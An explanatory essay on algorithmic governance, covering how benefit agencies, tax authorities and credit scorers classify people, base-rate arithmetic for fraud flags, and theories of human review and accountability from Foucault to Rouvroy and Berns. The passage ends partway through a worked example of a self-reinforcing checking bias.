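# Algorithmic governance: how automated classification sorts populations, and what human review can and cannot do about it

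## How a machine sorts a population

Algorithmic governance is the use of automated classification by states or companies to shape how people in a population behave and what opportunities they have. Classification here means using a rule or statistical model to assign a person to a category that decides or influences how an institution treats them. Tax authorities sort returns by whether to check them, banks sort loan applicants by credit risk, and some employment services sort jobseekers by how much help they seem likely to need. Institutions did this with clerks and card files before they had computers, but software makes it cheap enough to do for every person and every payment. Theorists disagree about what kind of government this amounts to, but the process is fairly simple, and all of its parts can be found in a benefits office.

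### One decision from end to end

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Because some requests are fraudulent, DWP runs requests through a model before it pays out any money. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the system, sets out the steps.

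The model receives the details of the claim in real time and returns a score. A score is a number that a model gives a person, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is. Here it is the probability that the request is fraudulent. The score has no effect until DWP applies a threshold, the score above which it treats a person differently. According to Counsel, the magazine of the bar of England and Wales, a claimant above the threshold gets a flag, a mark that puts the case in front of DWP staff. An employee then reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. Claimants below the threshold get their money automatically, unless another fraud control catches the request.

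Claimants whom the model flags and the employee clears wait a median of one day longer than the rest. Claimants whom the employee refuses can ask again or appeal, and the refusal does not by itself cause their underlying benefit claim to fail.

Some systems act on their predictions automatically. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes a commercial product, Fraud Detect, which uses administrative data, social media, credit reports and housing records to predict which applications for American public benefits are fraudulent, and automatically denies or suspends them. Other systems use a score only to rank cases. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates a second check on cases in SNAP, the American food aid programme, in which staff start with the riskiest case and work down. The cutoff depends on how many cases the staff have time to check, rather than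 being set in advance.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

Three kinds of software can produce a flag. Public agencies use all three, although the existing uses of language models that Chohlas-Wood cites do not involve benefit decisions.

With a hand-written rule, an official states the condition for flagging someone, and an outsider who obtains the rule can read it and argue with it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used such a rule when it matched Child Benefit records against Home Office travel data to find families who seemed to have left the country. The first full rollout, in 2025, opened 23,794 enquiries, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. A hand-written rule can also count points. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*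 (2025) builds a small example from American census data, using fifteen yes-or-no attributes such as self-employment, long overtime or large capital gains. It flags anyone who matches at least a set number of them, called the threshold.

To build a statistical model, developers take old cases that staff have already checked, and a program works out which combinations of characteristics went with errors, so nobody has to write the conditions by hand. Chohlas-Wood's risk model is trained on SNAP cases from 2022 and 2023 that state auditors had re-examined in depth, and then scores those from 2024. It uses household size, income, deductions, shelter costs, the size of the benefit and the time since the last approval. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, adds up a long series of small branching rules, each fitted to the mistakes left by the earlier ones. The model produces a probability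 of error without a reason, so a reviewer has to look for the error, and a high-risk case may contain none. Many American states already use predictive models to choose SNAP cases for review.

A large language model, software trained on large amounts of text, can read the file itself. In Chohlas-Wood's design, it would compare the pay stub with the wages the caseworker typed in, check the calculation against the state's written policy, and give the reviewer a specific discrepancy. This output is a draft finding, and a small further step would turn it into a recommended decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which is useful when one piece of software can do several of them. In the simulation, review guided by risk scores alone costs about seven times as much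 as review that combines them with language-model flags. That result assumes that the language model catches 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags are right. The model would also miss a job that the claimant never mentioned, because the documents would contain no trace of it. The government uses that Chohlas-Wood names are more modest, such as removing references to race from police reports and finding racial covenants in property records.

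Britain is moving towards using more models. In October 2025, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) listed one machine learning model in use at DWP, for advances, and four in development or testing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the department was testing a model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

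### One hundred thousand claimants

Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 claimants and pays 2% of them wrongly. That 2% is the base rate, the share of the whole population that has the property the system looks for. The agency's model flags 5,000 people, including half of those paid wrongly.

| | Paid wrongly | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
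| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The 4,000 people whom the agency pays correctly but the model flags are false positives. The 1,000 wrong payments that the model misses are false negatives. Some of these may be underpayments, in which case the person the model misses is losing money.

Two true statements about this model sound as if they describe different systems. It leaves about 96% of correctly paid claimants alone (94,000 of 98,000). And four out of five of its flags are wrong. The explanation lies in the sizes of the two groups. Half of a small group, 2,000 people, is 1,000. Four per cent of a very large group, 98,000 people, is about 4,000. Written as a formula, the share of flags that are right is the base rate times the detection rate, divided by that same product plus the share of correctly paid people times the rate at which the model flags them:

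(0.02 × 0.50) ÷ (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.041) ≈ 0.20

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The model classifies 95,000 of 100,000 people correctly, or 95%, but a program that flagged nobody would score 98%.

If the agency used the same model on a population with a base rate of 10%, about 58% of the flags would be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this calculation for COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. At the 17.3% base rate for violent reoffending in its Florida data, 47% of the flags are right. If the tool's discriminating power stayed the same, 18% would be right at a base rate of 5%, and 8% at a base rate of 2%.

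By that standard the imaginary agency has a good model. One flag in five is ten times better than picking claimants at random. DWP puts its advances model at around three times better than a random control group, and at a base rate of 2% that would mean six right flags in every hundred. (The real base rate among requests for advances may well be higher.)

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The middle row below shows the example. The figures in the other two rows are invented, but they follow the usual pattern of such trade-offs.

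| Threshold | Flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Wrong payments missed | Share of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 1,600 | 40% |
| As in the example | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Lower | 20,000 | 1,600 | 18,400 | 400 | 8% |

If the agency moves from the top row to the middle one, it finds 600 more wrong payments but wrongly flags 3,400 more people, between five and six for each extra payment found. If it moves from the middle row to the bottom one, it finds another 600 but wrongly flags 24 more people for each. The data can't settle where the agency should stop, so somebody has to decide how many correctly paid people it may wrongly flag to find one more wrong payment.

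### Where people choose

The threshold is the most visible of these decisions, but an earlier one determines what the model predicts. An agency may want to find fraud, but a model can learn only from what past records contain. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model, counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused the payment. It therefore measures the model's agreement with staff, and would count a wrongful refusal as a success.

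How large an error must be to count is also a choice. Chohlas-Wood's model uses the federal tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year, while DWP's annual statistics count errors from 10p. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records that the department completed 923,630 reviews of Universal Credit claims in 2024–25 and found 20% of the claims incorrect, including both overpayments and underpayments. This matches the hit rate in the example, but the random sample behind the annual statistics found 24%. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two exercises are hard to compare, since the reviews target larger errors and the sample counts tiny ones. Even so, a 20% hit rate shows no visible gain over chance here, though it is ten times better than chance in the example, where the base rate is 2%. A hit rate means little without the base rate, which depends on what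 the agency counts as an error. For the same reason, the example's 2% is only loosely tied to real figures. It is close to the 2.2% that ministers gave for benefit fraud in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), but official fraud rates of this kind measure money, and the share of claimants could be quite different.

Errors can also come from the records a system uses. HMRC's travel data included airline bookings that nobody had used, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, so a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate could look like a family that had emigrated. HMRC also removed an employment check when it expanded the scheme, according to the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons. Of the matches that HMRC investigated, 54% turned out to be ineligible claimants in the pilot and 38% in the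 rollout. Removing the check is an obvious possible cause of the fall, though there may be others.

Leaving a characteristic out of a model does not necessarily remove its influence. The IMA (2026), the British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, was assured in confidence that nationality is not a risk factor in the advances model. The model still referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused referred requests from both groups at equivalent rates. Presumably other details of a claim correlate with nationality. DWP said it would retrain the model.

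Finally, someone decides what happens when a person is flagged. HMRC stopped child benefit payments first and made enquiries afterwards. It cut off over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, in a rollout that saved £60 million, according to figures in the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. An institution that bears none of the harm from a false accusation has little reason to act differently. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) derives this in a mathematical model of a firm that screens applicants. Such a firm prefers harsh penalties and few checks, whereas a planner who counts the harm to honest applicants checks more and punishes less.

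A flag can also lead to help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about 2% of people facing eviction turn to homelessness services within a year, the same base rate as in the example. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines a model that ranks them for rental assistance. Of the 100 people ranked highest, 25 became homeless within a year and 32 within four. Most of those flagged did not become homeless in that time, but these errors would give rental assistance to people who were still at risk of eviction.

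### Where a person may look

Human review is a person's examination of a machine's output about an individual, before or after it takes effect. In the advances system, it happens between the flag and the payment. DWP mixes in cases from a random control group and does not show the employee a score or disclose that a model sent the case. In HMRC's scheme, claimants got a chance to prove their eligibility after their payments had stopped. Appeals come later still, and only for people who bring them. No one has to review the 95,000 people the model did not flag, unless the agency also checks a random sample.

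Official descriptions are easy to misread because of where the reviewer sits in the process. DWP told Parliament in October 2026 that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is compatible with a model that refers requests to an employee, who then decides whether to pay. The department also withholds how widely it uses the advances model, under an exemption in freedom of information law, so an outsider cannot fill in the four boxes of the table for that model.

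An employee who clears one of the 4,000 corrects that person's case, but usually had no say in what the model predicts, which records it uses, where the threshold lies or what happens to people above it. Accountability requires more than correcting a case. An actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Who is accountable to the 4,000 in this sense, and does adding a human reviewer change that?

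## What algorithmic governance means

Whether anyone is accountable to those 4,000 claimants depends partly on what kind of power the agency has over them. A judge's ruling and a price both affect what people get, but people can appeal only the ruling. Scholars have compared sorting by software to both, and they use several names for it. Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, complains that research groups with similar concerns talk past one another because each has its own vocabulary. However, some of the terms cover systems that others leave out.

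### Governance, regulation and algocracy

Katzenbach and Ulbricht give one of the broadest definitions in *Algorithmic governance* (2019). They define governance as coordination between actors through rules, and call it algorithmic when it incorporates "particularly complex computer-based epistemic procedures", meaning computer procedures for finding things out. The resulting order only has to be stable enough for people to form expectations, so a video platform's ranking can govern what its users film even if no one at the company intended that effect. They concede that what counts as complex depends on the context, and they include software that works on small datasets and never learns.

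The legal scholar Karen Yeung prefers the narrower term algorithmic regulation. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) restates her 2017 definition of regulation as an intentional attempt to manage risk or alter behaviour to reach a goal set in advance. A side effect of a ranking is therefore not regulation. In Yeung's account, a regulator sets a standard, gathers information and intervenes. She borrows these three functions from cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback, and gives each function two settings.

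| Function | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Fixed, like an ordinary speed limit | Adaptive, like a speed limit that software moves with the traffic |
| Gathering information | Records of what people have done | Predictions inferred from data |
| Intervening | Software carries out the consequence | Software makes a recommendation to a person |

Three functions with two possible settings each give eight types. A roadside camera that triggers a fine without human involvement combines a fixed standard, a record and an automatic consequence. Fraud Detect, the product that suspends American benefits, differs from the camera only in acting on a prediction rather than a record. DWP's advances model also predicts, but an employee decides what happens to the people it flags.

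Flags don't fit the last row of the table well. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss work by Bellanova and de Goede on air passenger and bank transfer data in counter-terrorism. In that work, flags fall somewhere between a recommendation and an automatic sanction. When officers single out a traveller for scrutiny, the traveller finds it inconvenient and worrying, although nobody means it as a punishment. A claimant who waits an extra day for an advance and then gets it is in a similar position. Bellanova and de Goede also doubt that regulators always set their goals beforehand, since an aim like "security" can stay vague and shift as the work goes on.

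Ulbricht is an author of both papers, so "governance" and "regulation" hardly belong to rival groups of scholars. Ulbricht and Yeung find no clear-cut difference in how scholars use the two words, and they attribute the choice largely to academic training. They themselves use "regulation" to mean the deliberate part of governance.

The term "algocracy" comes from the study of work. Aneesh (2009), in *Global Labor*, studied people in India who worked online for corporations in the United States without direct bureaucratic control, and concluded that the software's design organised their labour. Code organises an algocracy, as prices organise a market and legal rules organise a bureaucracy. An office worker can break a rule and face the consequences, but cannot take an action if the software has no button for it. Danaher brought the term into political philosophy, using it for systems that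 limit how far people can take part in public decisions or understand them. He regards these limits as a threat to legitimacy. His later chapter *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* uses the term for algorithmic governance generally and argues that it can free people as well as constrain them.

"Government by algorithm" is the least precise of these labels. Some writers use it as a synonym for algorithmic regulation. Taken literally, it suggests the state alone and leaves out the banks, insurers and platforms that do much of the sorting.

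All these terms concern governing people with software. The governance of algorithms, by contrast, is the control that legislators, courts and watchdogs exercise over the software itself. *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (Latzer and Just, 2020) covers both. The DWP governs by algorithm when its model flags a claimant, and the IMA's examination of how often the model flags foreign nationals was governance of an algorithm. "Algorithmic regulation" can mean either. Ulbricht and Yeung consider this ambiguity productive, though readers may find it less useful.

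For examining human review, it is useful to define algorithmic governance as automated classification that shapes a population's conduct and opportunities. This definition is narrower than Katzenbach and Ulbricht's because it requires the software to classify people, but wider because it includes software that applies only a single hand-written rule.

Katzenbach and Ulbricht also classify the systems themselves by how transparent they are and whether a person makes or approves the decisions. They call a transparent system "autonomy-friendly" if humans decide and "licensed" if the software acts alone. An opaque system is "trust-based" with a human decision-maker and "out-of-control" without one. They put most predictive policing in the trust-based class, but note that officers may be unable to overrule the software, which would in effect move a system into one of the automated classes. DWP's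 advances model, parts of which the department keeps from the public, also looks trust-based.

### How populations became governable

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used "government" to mean any attempt, by a state or anyone else, to direct how other people behave. *The Ghost in the Legal Machine* (Harkens, 2018) calls this the "conduct of conduct". Governmentality covers both the ways of thinking that make such attempts seem workable and the techniques used to carry them out.

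In lectures he gave in Paris in 1978, Foucault explained the idea with three diseases. Medieval towns shut lepers out. Later authorities divided plague towns into districts, confined people to their houses and inspected them. In the eighteenth century, administrators facing smallpox began counting how many people caught it, at what ages, how many died and how inoculation affected those figures. They tried to change the rates without supervising anyone's daily life. Foucault called this approach security. It needs statistics because a population has birth and death rates that no individual has, and officials can act on those rates only after somebody has calculated them.

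The norm also changes from a standard set before measuring to one derived from the measurements. An army drilling recruits starts with a model of the correct movement and measures each recruit against it. A public health administrator instead uses the distribution of cases to work out what is normal and how much illness to tolerate.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott described what states do to a society so that officials can count it, and called the result legibility. States imposed permanent surnames, uniform weights and maps of every plot of land because tax collectors from the capital could not understand local customs. These simplifications left out whatever officials did not need, and officials then often rebuilt the place to match the map. German foresters, for example, planted single species in straight rows, which were easy to count, but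 later generations of trees grew badly. Scott would have recognised HMRC's error with the unused airline bookings, which were easy to read but did not show that the family had stayed at home.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023) extend Scott's account to machine learning in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. They argue that algorithms classify people as bureaucracies do, though into very different categories, and also allocate things as self-adjusting markets do, but using feedback other than prices. A learning system can form its own groupings and revise them with each new batch of data, whereas Scott's officials had to settle on a category before using it.

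Gilles Deleuze thought that the closed institutions Foucault had described, such as the prison, the barracks and the factory, were giving way to control over people on the move. In a 1990 essay he borrowed an image from his collaborator Félix Guattari, of a city whose residents open barriers with an electronic card that may not work on a particular day or between certain hours. The residents are not locked up, but a computer tracks each person's position and grants or withholds passage. Deleuze called people under such control "dividuals", divided into pieces of data that institutions can use separately. The essay is only a few pages long and is more a forecast than a study, but a claimant whose advance depends on a real-time score faces a similar barrier.

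### The argument of Rouvroy and Berns

The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns took up Foucault's idea of security and argued that data mining had changed it. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), they call the new form algorithmic governmentality, which means governing through the automated collection and analysis of bulk data to model, anticipate and influence what people might do. They describe three steps, which in practice run together.

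First, institutions collect traces of what people do, such as a purchase, a journey or the use of a word. People mostly leave these traces behind rather than hand them over. Organisations store the data by default, before anyone knows how it will be used, so people have no clear purpose to consent to. Once removed from its context, each item seems too trivial to protect and too unprocessed to be false.

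Second, software searches the traces for correlations. Traditional statisticians started with a hypothesis and tested it, whereas machine learning derives hypotheses from the data. Rouvroy and Berns do not object to correlation itself, but they worry that people will forget how it differs from causation. They think refusing to act on correlations alone is part of politics.

Third, institutions match individuals to the resulting profiles and act before the individuals do. People can usually see the facts about themselves but not the profile from which an institution infers their intentions. The institution can then change their surroundings instead of questioning them or giving them orders. Rouvroy and Berns illustrate this with a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days. The airline, which they don't name, quotes €180 on its site. The traveller checks elsewhere,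 comes back half an hour later and finds a price of €230, because the site has profiled the traveller as a captive customer. Alarmed by the rise, the traveller buys in a hurry, although the ticket still costs €180 from another computer.

Rouvroy and Berns draw two conclusions from these steps. The first is that this power needs no declared norm. Nineteenth-century statistics referred to an average, and the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet treated the average man as an ideal of the great, the beautiful and the good. Official statistics also depend on conventions, such as who counts as unemployed, which the public can dispute. In their view, a profile refers to neither an average nor a convention. It places each case in a changing set of relations between measurements, and the norm seems to emerge from reality by itself. The published translation, *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects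 of Emancipation* (2013), uses the phrase "a-normative objectivity" for this.

They also conclude that this power never addresses the person as a subject, someone who has reasons and can give them. It takes in fragments smaller than a person, such as a click, and builds profiles larger than a person, and nobody has to explain themselves at any point. Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, contrasts this with law, which threatens punishment but leaves people able to disobey. A court then has to hear why they did. Trials are slow and come late, but Rouvroy values the delay because it gives people room to argue about the rule itself. Algorithmic government tries to make disobedience improbable in advance, and if it succeeds, there is no hearing. She even suggests that it may chill behaviour less than visible surveillance does, since people cannot conform to a norm they cannot see.

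If both conclusions are right, accountability is unlikely, because a flagged person would have no stated rule to dispute and no opportunity to object.

### How much of the argument survives

The premise about traces is true of some systems but not others. Fraud Detect draws on social media and housing records, and HMRC used families' holiday bookings. DWP's advances model, however, uses the details of the claim. Claimants supply these deliberately to get the money, and they know that the department will check them, though they may not expect a model to do it.

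The choices people make when they build a model count against the claim that there is no norm. A model that predicts fraud serves a very old norm against lying to get public money. People also decide what counts as fraud in the training data and where to set the threshold. Rouvroy and Berns foresee part of this objection, and accept that such systems arise from human intentions and reflect their designers' expectations. They claim only that data mining doesn't compare a case with a general norm or average. But a threshold makes that kind of comparison, because it holds everybody to one cutoff and treats the people above it differently.

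The weaker claim, that nobody has declared the norm, still stands. Rouvroy herself calls profiles implicit norms and contrasts them with the explicit, deliberated rules of law. This is a fair description of many systems, but secrecy is a policy that institutions can change. Katzenbach and Ulbricht point out that programmers have to spell out a rule before they can code it, so disclosed software may reveal more about an agency's assumptions than its clerks' habits did. They cite the controversies over unemployment risk scores in Austria and Poland. Rouvroy could answer that publishing the target and the threshold discloses only the parts people chose, and that the program worked out the part in between from the data.

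False alarms use up staff time, so agencies that try to prevent fraud or terrorism set thresholds and rank cases. Rouvroy and Berns go too far when they argue that a false alarm never counts as a failure in this work because the aim is to miss no true case, however many false alarms that takes. An agency that believed this would flag everyone. Agencies can, however, fail to count the harm to the person flagged.

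Rouvroy and Berns's claim about the subject needs a similar adjustment. DWP's refused claimants can appeal, and HMRC's families did eventually get a hearing, so people in both systems could give an account of themselves. Rouvroy and Berns can reply that nobody asked the families anything until the money had stopped. They claim only that power no longer reaches people mainly through their understanding and will, not that people lose those capacities. Read this way, their claim is that the institution classifies people first and listens later, if they object. That is true of both British systems, and the delay matters a good deal to people who have no money in the meantime.

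Ulbricht and Yeung describe a study by Festic in which people did not blindly follow recommendations from the algorithmic applications they used in everyday life. The small group who were aware of the risks had developed ways of coping. This evidence is of limited use here, because a claimant can't ignore a stopped payment the way a user can ignore a recommended video.

Harkens accepts much of Rouvroy's description but rejects two of her conclusions. Rouvroy thinks neoliberalism produces the kind of people it depends on, who constantly manage and evaluate themselves like small firms, whereas algorithmic government produces no kind of subject. Harkens sees algorithmic government as a continuation of neoliberalism. The sociologists Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose used the term "government at a distance" for steering conduct from afar through calculations rather than direct orders, and Harkens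 considers algorithms ideal tools for it. Some car insurers, for instance, fit a box that records how a customer drives, and charge careful drivers less.

A driver who knows about the box has a reason to brake more gently, which is the kind of self-management Harkens describes. The traveller to Pisa doesn't know that a profile exists and learns from it only to hurry. Both accounts seem right about their own examples, which differ in whether people know about the score and can change it. Hidden fraud flags are closer to Rouvroy's case.

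Harkens also disagrees with Rouvroy about how to criticise algorithmic predictions. Rouvroy sets aside whether the predictions are valid, because she is interested in what people give up by relying on them. Harkens thinks criticism can start with their inaccuracy. The news organisation ProPublica compared risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the following two years. It found that the system wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The journalists were able to criticise the scores even though the company that produced them would not disclose how it calculated them. Harkens also imagines a lawyer who lets the other side introduce algorithmic evidence in order to attack its accuracy at trial.

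Rouvroy and Harkens are closer on the value of courts than their dispute suggests, since Rouvroy's chapter also defends legal process. The practical difficulty is getting to court, because a lawyer needs a client who knows about the profile and a case that reaches a hearing. Harkens makes a conceptual argument, calls for fieldwork to test it, and admits that creative criticism of this sort is "much easier said than done".

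Another objection is that a system can do serious harm without data mining. HMRC's travel match built no profile and predicted nothing, yet thousands of eligible claimants lost their payments because of it. But Rouvroy and Berns set out to describe data mining and profiling, not every government computer, and HMRC's scheme included two of their three steps, lacking only the mining. HMRC used traces that families had left for another purpose, and it acted before asking them. The lack of mining also made the scheme easier to attack, because anyone who learned the rule could see that people do not always take the flights they book. Mining can make the harm from automated classification harder to argue with, but it is not what makes the classification harmful. "Algorithmic governmentality" is best kept for the theory of government through profiles, and "algorithmic governance" for the wider practice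 that includes HMRC's rule.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an insurer's software assigns every address to a risk band by postcode and sets the premium accordingly. This is algorithmic governance, because the software classifies people across a whole market and the class affects what they pay. It is also algorithmic regulation in Yeung's sense, because the insurer is deliberately managing risk. Rouvroy and Berns's theory fits this case less well, because the insurer treats each resident as an average of the neighbourhood, as traditional statistics does, and uses a publicly known category, the postcode. A box in the car that records how each person drives is closer to what they describe. They object that pricing by each person's actual risk undoes the sharing of risk, and with it the idea of insurance.

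A means test that clerks apply on paper, using a form and a table of income limits, is not algorithmic governance. It governs a population in Foucault's sense and makes people legible in Scott's, but no machine does the classifying. The paper version can be just as harsh, and a clerk can apply it just as mechanically. In *Digital Weberianism*, named after Max Weber, the sociologist of bureaucracy, Muellerleile and Robertson (2018) doubt that digital tools have destroyed bureaucratic order and see subtler changes. The boundary is therefore thin. If the clerk types the same figures into a program that returns "not eligible", the system falls within the definition, even though the applicant gets the same answer from the same rule. But the clerk no longer works out the result, and a mistake in the program affects every office that uses it.

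A spam filter usually falls outside the narrower definition of algorithmic governance because it classifies messages rather than people or organisations, and a filter that someone trains on their own inbox governs no population in any case. Katzenbach and Ulbricht's wider definition could include a large email provider's filter, since they treat the automated moderation of posts as a leading example of algorithmic governance. The provider's filter would also meet the narrower definition, as a minor case, if it rated senders and sent everything from low-rated ones to the junk folder. It would then be classifying people and organisations, and a small charity might find that its appeals reached nobody.

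A credit score is the clearest case of the four. A company calculates a number for each of many adults, and lenders use it to decide who can borrow and at what price. Research that Katzenbach and Ulbricht cite finds that such scores can add a new ranking on top of social class, often at the expense of the poor. Rouvroy and Berns are only half right about credit scores, since borrowers may not know the formula but many know they have a score and try to raise it. The definition applies whether a computer or a loan officer refuses the loan, because the score has already classified the applicant by the time the officer opens the file.

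## What classification does to the people classified

A low credit score can make it harder for an American to get insurance, housing or a job, as well as a loan, although the companies that calculate the score designed it to predict who repays debts. This kind of reuse is probably the easiest way to see how a category changes a person's life, and it is much older than computers.

### One category, many uses

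*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by the American scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examines classifications that people rarely notice until they suffer from one. Its harshest case is South Africa under apartheid, where officials assigned every person a race, which determined where the person could live, whom they could marry and which schools would take their children. Officials sometimes put members of the same family in different races. Bowker and Star used the word "torque" for the strain on people whose lives did not fit their category.

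Oscar Gandy's *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) described how companies and governments used personal information in databases to sort people by their presumed economic or political value. David Lyon called this social sorting, and argued that surveillance raises questions of justice as well as privacy, because the categories affect people's chances in life.

Max Weber held that people share a class situation when their property and skills give them similar chances. In *Classification Situations* (2017), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy add scores to property and skills. A classification situation is a position that a scoring system gives someone in a market and that affects their chances in life. Some classifications determine whether people can enter a market, as when a bank refuses to open an account, while others let people in and set the price.

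Suppose a woman's low credit score rules out an ordinary bank loan. She borrows from a payday lender, typically at an annualised rate above 400%, and has trouble repaying. Fourcade and Healy cite economists' research finding that such borrowing traps people in debt and leads to more bankruptcies. If she goes bankrupt, her score falls further. She may well have been a risky borrower already, but the terms of the loan made her riskier, and the next landlord or insurer who checks her score sees only the lower number.

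A bad score does more damage in some countries than in others. Fourcade and Healy point out that American-style scores are much less common in countries with more developed welfare states, and that many Americans borrow to cover basic expenses or medical bills. Where the state covers those costs, fewer people need to qualify for a loan.

Scores also become categories. After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks would lend only to people with credit scores in the higher brackets, for example above 700. The difference between 699 and 701 is trivial as a measurement, but a cutoff at 700 creates two kinds of borrower. *Categories All the Way Down* (Fourcade and Healy, 2017) argues that people also build new scores on categories they have come to regard as natural. After several rounds of this, it is hard to trace where the scores and categories originated.

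Fourcade and Healy's book *The Ordinal Society* (2024) extends their argument from credit to digital life in general. *Every Relevant Detail*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, describes the book's example of TrueSkill, which Microsoft uses to rank Xbox players and match them with opponents of similar ability. Fourcade and Healy think companies are extending such real-time ranking from games to work, borrowing and dating. They call the value of a person's position across all these rankings "eigencapital", though they admit that nobody adds it up into one figure.

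The reviewer finds most of this persuasive but can't tell whether the book objects to the ranking itself, which makes life more rigid, or to the inequality that results. Some rankings are unequal without being unjust, since nobody has a right to be as sought after as everyone else on a dating app. The answer affects what to do about credit scores, because if the problem is inequality, a perfectly accurate and fully explained score would still leave the poorest borrowers paying the most.

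### People who adjust to their category

Classifying people can also change them, and the category may then have to change to fit. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) illustrates it with multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms their doctors expected. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists made this part of the standard description. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there would never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were for gay people, but he visited one in 1991.

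Hacking attributes these effects not just to the name but to the interaction of the classification, the people, the institutions, the experts, and what experts and the public believe about the condition. In this case the institutions included clinics and television talk shows. He avoids the question of whether the disorder was real. He claims that in 1955 nobody understood themselves or dealt with their family and doctors as a "multiple", and that by 1985 people did. He once thought that human categories formed a special class because they loop, but he had given up that idea by 2006, so whether a category loops has to be found out case by case.

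Recent experiments show that people present themselves differently when they expect software to assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with a total of 13,342 people. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college, and the researchers told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those expecting an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They believed that an AI would value analysis more than a person would. Goergen and colleagues note that this belief may be wrong, in which case applicants could be hiding qualities that the software rewards.

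The effects are modest, and most of the evidence is self-reported. A test with 278 real applications on the freelancing site Upwork gave results in the same direction, but the researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to advertisements. No employer revised its criteria in response, which would have completed the loop. An employer might do so because, if everyone presents themselves as analytical, the trait no longer separates applicants and the employer has to look for something else.

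Borrowers learn what raises a credit score and change their behaviour accordingly, with help from an industry of advisers, and lenders keep adjusting the scores in response. Borrowers are not equally able to take part in this. In a 2009 American survey cited by Fourcade and Healy, 56% of people with incomes above $75,000 had obtained their credit report, against 18% of those with incomes below $25,000. Other people can also manipulate a borrower's score. Some fraudulent companies make many credit inquiries about a customer just before negotiating a loan, because the inquiries lower the score and so justify a higher interest rate.

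People may act strategically to get a better decision, as applicants might if a college published its admission rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls this an adversarial feedback loop. The designer may want this response, as a tax authority would if taxpayers became honest to avoid a flag. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) shows mathematically that a rule with a threshold can maximise accuracy by changing the base rate. Higher accuracy can therefore mean that people have changed, not that the software has got better at telling them apart. At the imaginary benefits agency, for instance, if the fear of checks halved the number of wrong payments, the useless program that flags nobody would go from 98% accuracy to 99%.

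People can't deliberately adjust their behavior to a flag they don't know about. The flag can still change them because, as Hacking insists, the loop can run through institutions. A claimant whom an agency investigates three years in a row may stop claiming without learning that a model selected the case.

### Two districts with the same rate

A classification can also reinforce itself even when nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose an agency checks people in two districts of equal size, and the true rate of wrongdoing is 10% in both. For historical reasons, it makes 600 checks in the first district and 400 in the second.

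| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Checks | 600 | 400 |
| Cases found | 60 | 40 |

The agency then trains a system on the recorded cases. Sixty per cent of them come from the first district, so the system sends 60% of next year's checks there, and those checks produce 60% of next year's recorded cases. The gap persists indefinitely, and each year's records seem to confirm it. If the agency instead moves 100 checks a year to whichever district has more recorded cases, the gap widens, and after four years the first district gets all 1,000 checks.

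Some algebra shows why the records never correct the mistake. Let s be the first district's share of the checks. Its share of the cases found is

0.10s ÷ (0.10s + 0.10(1 − s)) = s

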